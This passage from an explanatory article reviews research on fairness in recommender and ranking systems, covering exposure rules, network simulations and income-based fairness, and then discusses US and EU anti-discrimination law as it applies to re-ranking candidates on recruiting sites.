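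Real users also make mistakes. The researchers derive how many users per pair are enough to give the better creator a 95% chance of coming out ahead. If users judge correctly 90% of the time, the formula gives 22 users per pair, or about 218,000 users for 100 creators. At 75% accuracy, it gives 140 per pair, or nearly 1.4 million. A social platform could find that many people, but a recruiting site has far fewer employers who want, say, a payroll accountant, and those employers have no reason to agree on who is best.

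Jaoua and colleagues tested fairness to individual creators, not to groups. Exploration should narrow a gap between groups if one group has more newcomers or shorter histories on the site. It would do little for a group that the site already has plenty of data on and ranks slightly lower.

### Equal exposure and growing networks

Equal exposure in each list doesn't necessarily lead to equal results over time. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated a social network that suggests new contacts. The network had 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group, and majority members started with about 30% more connections on average. People were more likely to connect if they already had large networks, shared contacts or were similar.

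The researchers ran the simulation for 2,500 steps. With no fairness rule, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and its lead in average connections doubled from 30% to 60%. A rule requiring equal average exposure for both groups cut the majority's share of exposure to 66.3%, very close to its share of the members. The gap in connections still grew, but much more slowly. The average minority member finished with about two more connections than without the rule.

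So equal exposure did less harm than sorting but did not stop the loop. It controlled who appeared in the suggestions, but majority members still had larger networks, so they came back for suggestions more often, and the people suggested to them were more likely to become connections. A rule that equalised the expected number of new connections in each list, instead of exposure, worked slightly better. Under that rule, the majority made up 65.4% of the people who gained a connection by being suggested. Its share was 68.7% when both people in each new connection were counted, because majority members also made more of the connections.

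The researchers also analysed a simpler model, in which each new member joins by connecting to one existing member. Suppose 35% of members belong to the minority, and people accept 70% of suggested contacts from their own group and 30% from the other group. In this model, the gap levels off instead of growing, and minority members end up with 12% fewer connections on average than majority members. If both groups get equal exposure, the gap shrinks to 7%, according to their formula.

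Akpinar and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from a music simulation, where repeatedly correcting the recommendations for gender led the algorithm to recommend more fairly by itself. The difference may come from how people respond. When someone plays a song, the algorithm gets new evidence in the artist's favour, but a suggested contact gains nothing if the user ignores the suggestion. A recruiting site is probably somewhere in between, since a profile view gives the site some evidence even if the employer doesn't contact the candidate.

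### When exposure doesn't pay equally

In the shortlisting experiments, two groups with nearly equal exposure could still have different chances of being chosen. Timing can cause a similar problem even without prejudice. Suppose two restaurants each get 100 views on a delivery app, one at lunchtime, when 10% of viewers order, and the other in mid-afternoon, when 2% do. The first gets ten orders and the second gets two. Similarly, an accountant whose profile appears while an employer is drawing up a shortlist gains more than one whose profile appears after interviews have begun.

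Li and colleagues therefore propose sharing out income instead, a term they use to include orders and other benefits. In their model, income is exposure multiplied by the value of a unit of exposure at that moment, and a ranking is fair if each item's total income is proportional to its relevance. They tested this on standard web-search datasets, giving each document a changing value taken from real advertising or shopping logs.

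In one test with known relevance, sorting by relevance gave an income unfairness of 24.2. FairCo, adapted to track income, cut this to 2.2, and the researchers' new method cut it to 1.2. Ranking quality fell by 14% with FairCo and 12% with the new method, much more than on the news page. Each method was set to be as fair as possible, so a site could accept more unfairness in return for better rankings.

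The test doesn't measure how unequal incomes would be under a ranking that equalises exposure, because the researchers gave the older methods the income data too. They also assigned the income patterns to documents arbitrarily, so the experiment contains no groups of people who systematically appear at bad times. On a job site, the method would need an estimate of what each view is worth to each candidate. If the site based that estimate on past hires, employers' preferences could re-enter the ranking.

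### Does the law allow re-ranking by group?

Inverse propensity weighting and trials for newcomers don't require a site to know anyone's gender or race. FairCo, linear programming and LinkedIn's DetGreedy need that information to balance those groups, and using it creates a legal risk. Kumar, Grosz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* that anti-discrimination law covers hiring decisions whether or not software helped to make them.

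In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from treating candidates differently because of race or sex. Since 1991, it has also banned adjusting employment test results on those grounds. A relevance score isn't obviously an employment test, but adding points to every woman's score looks much like the practice Congress banned. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of how the results differed by race, without strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for discrimination. Changing a ranking formula for everyone before a search is therefore legally safer than reordering particular candidates after seeing their race or sex.

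EU law leaves more room for positive action on gender, but the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preference. Where women are under-represented, employers may favour a woman over an equally qualified man, provided they consider his individual circumstances. They may not favour a clearly less qualified candidate. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women where women were under-represented. A guaranteed interview is closer to a place on a search page than to a job offer, though the case concerned public employers, not recruiting sites.

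The EU AI Act classes systems that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It lets their providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The Act doesn't override the limits on positive action. Its original text applied the main duties for hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.
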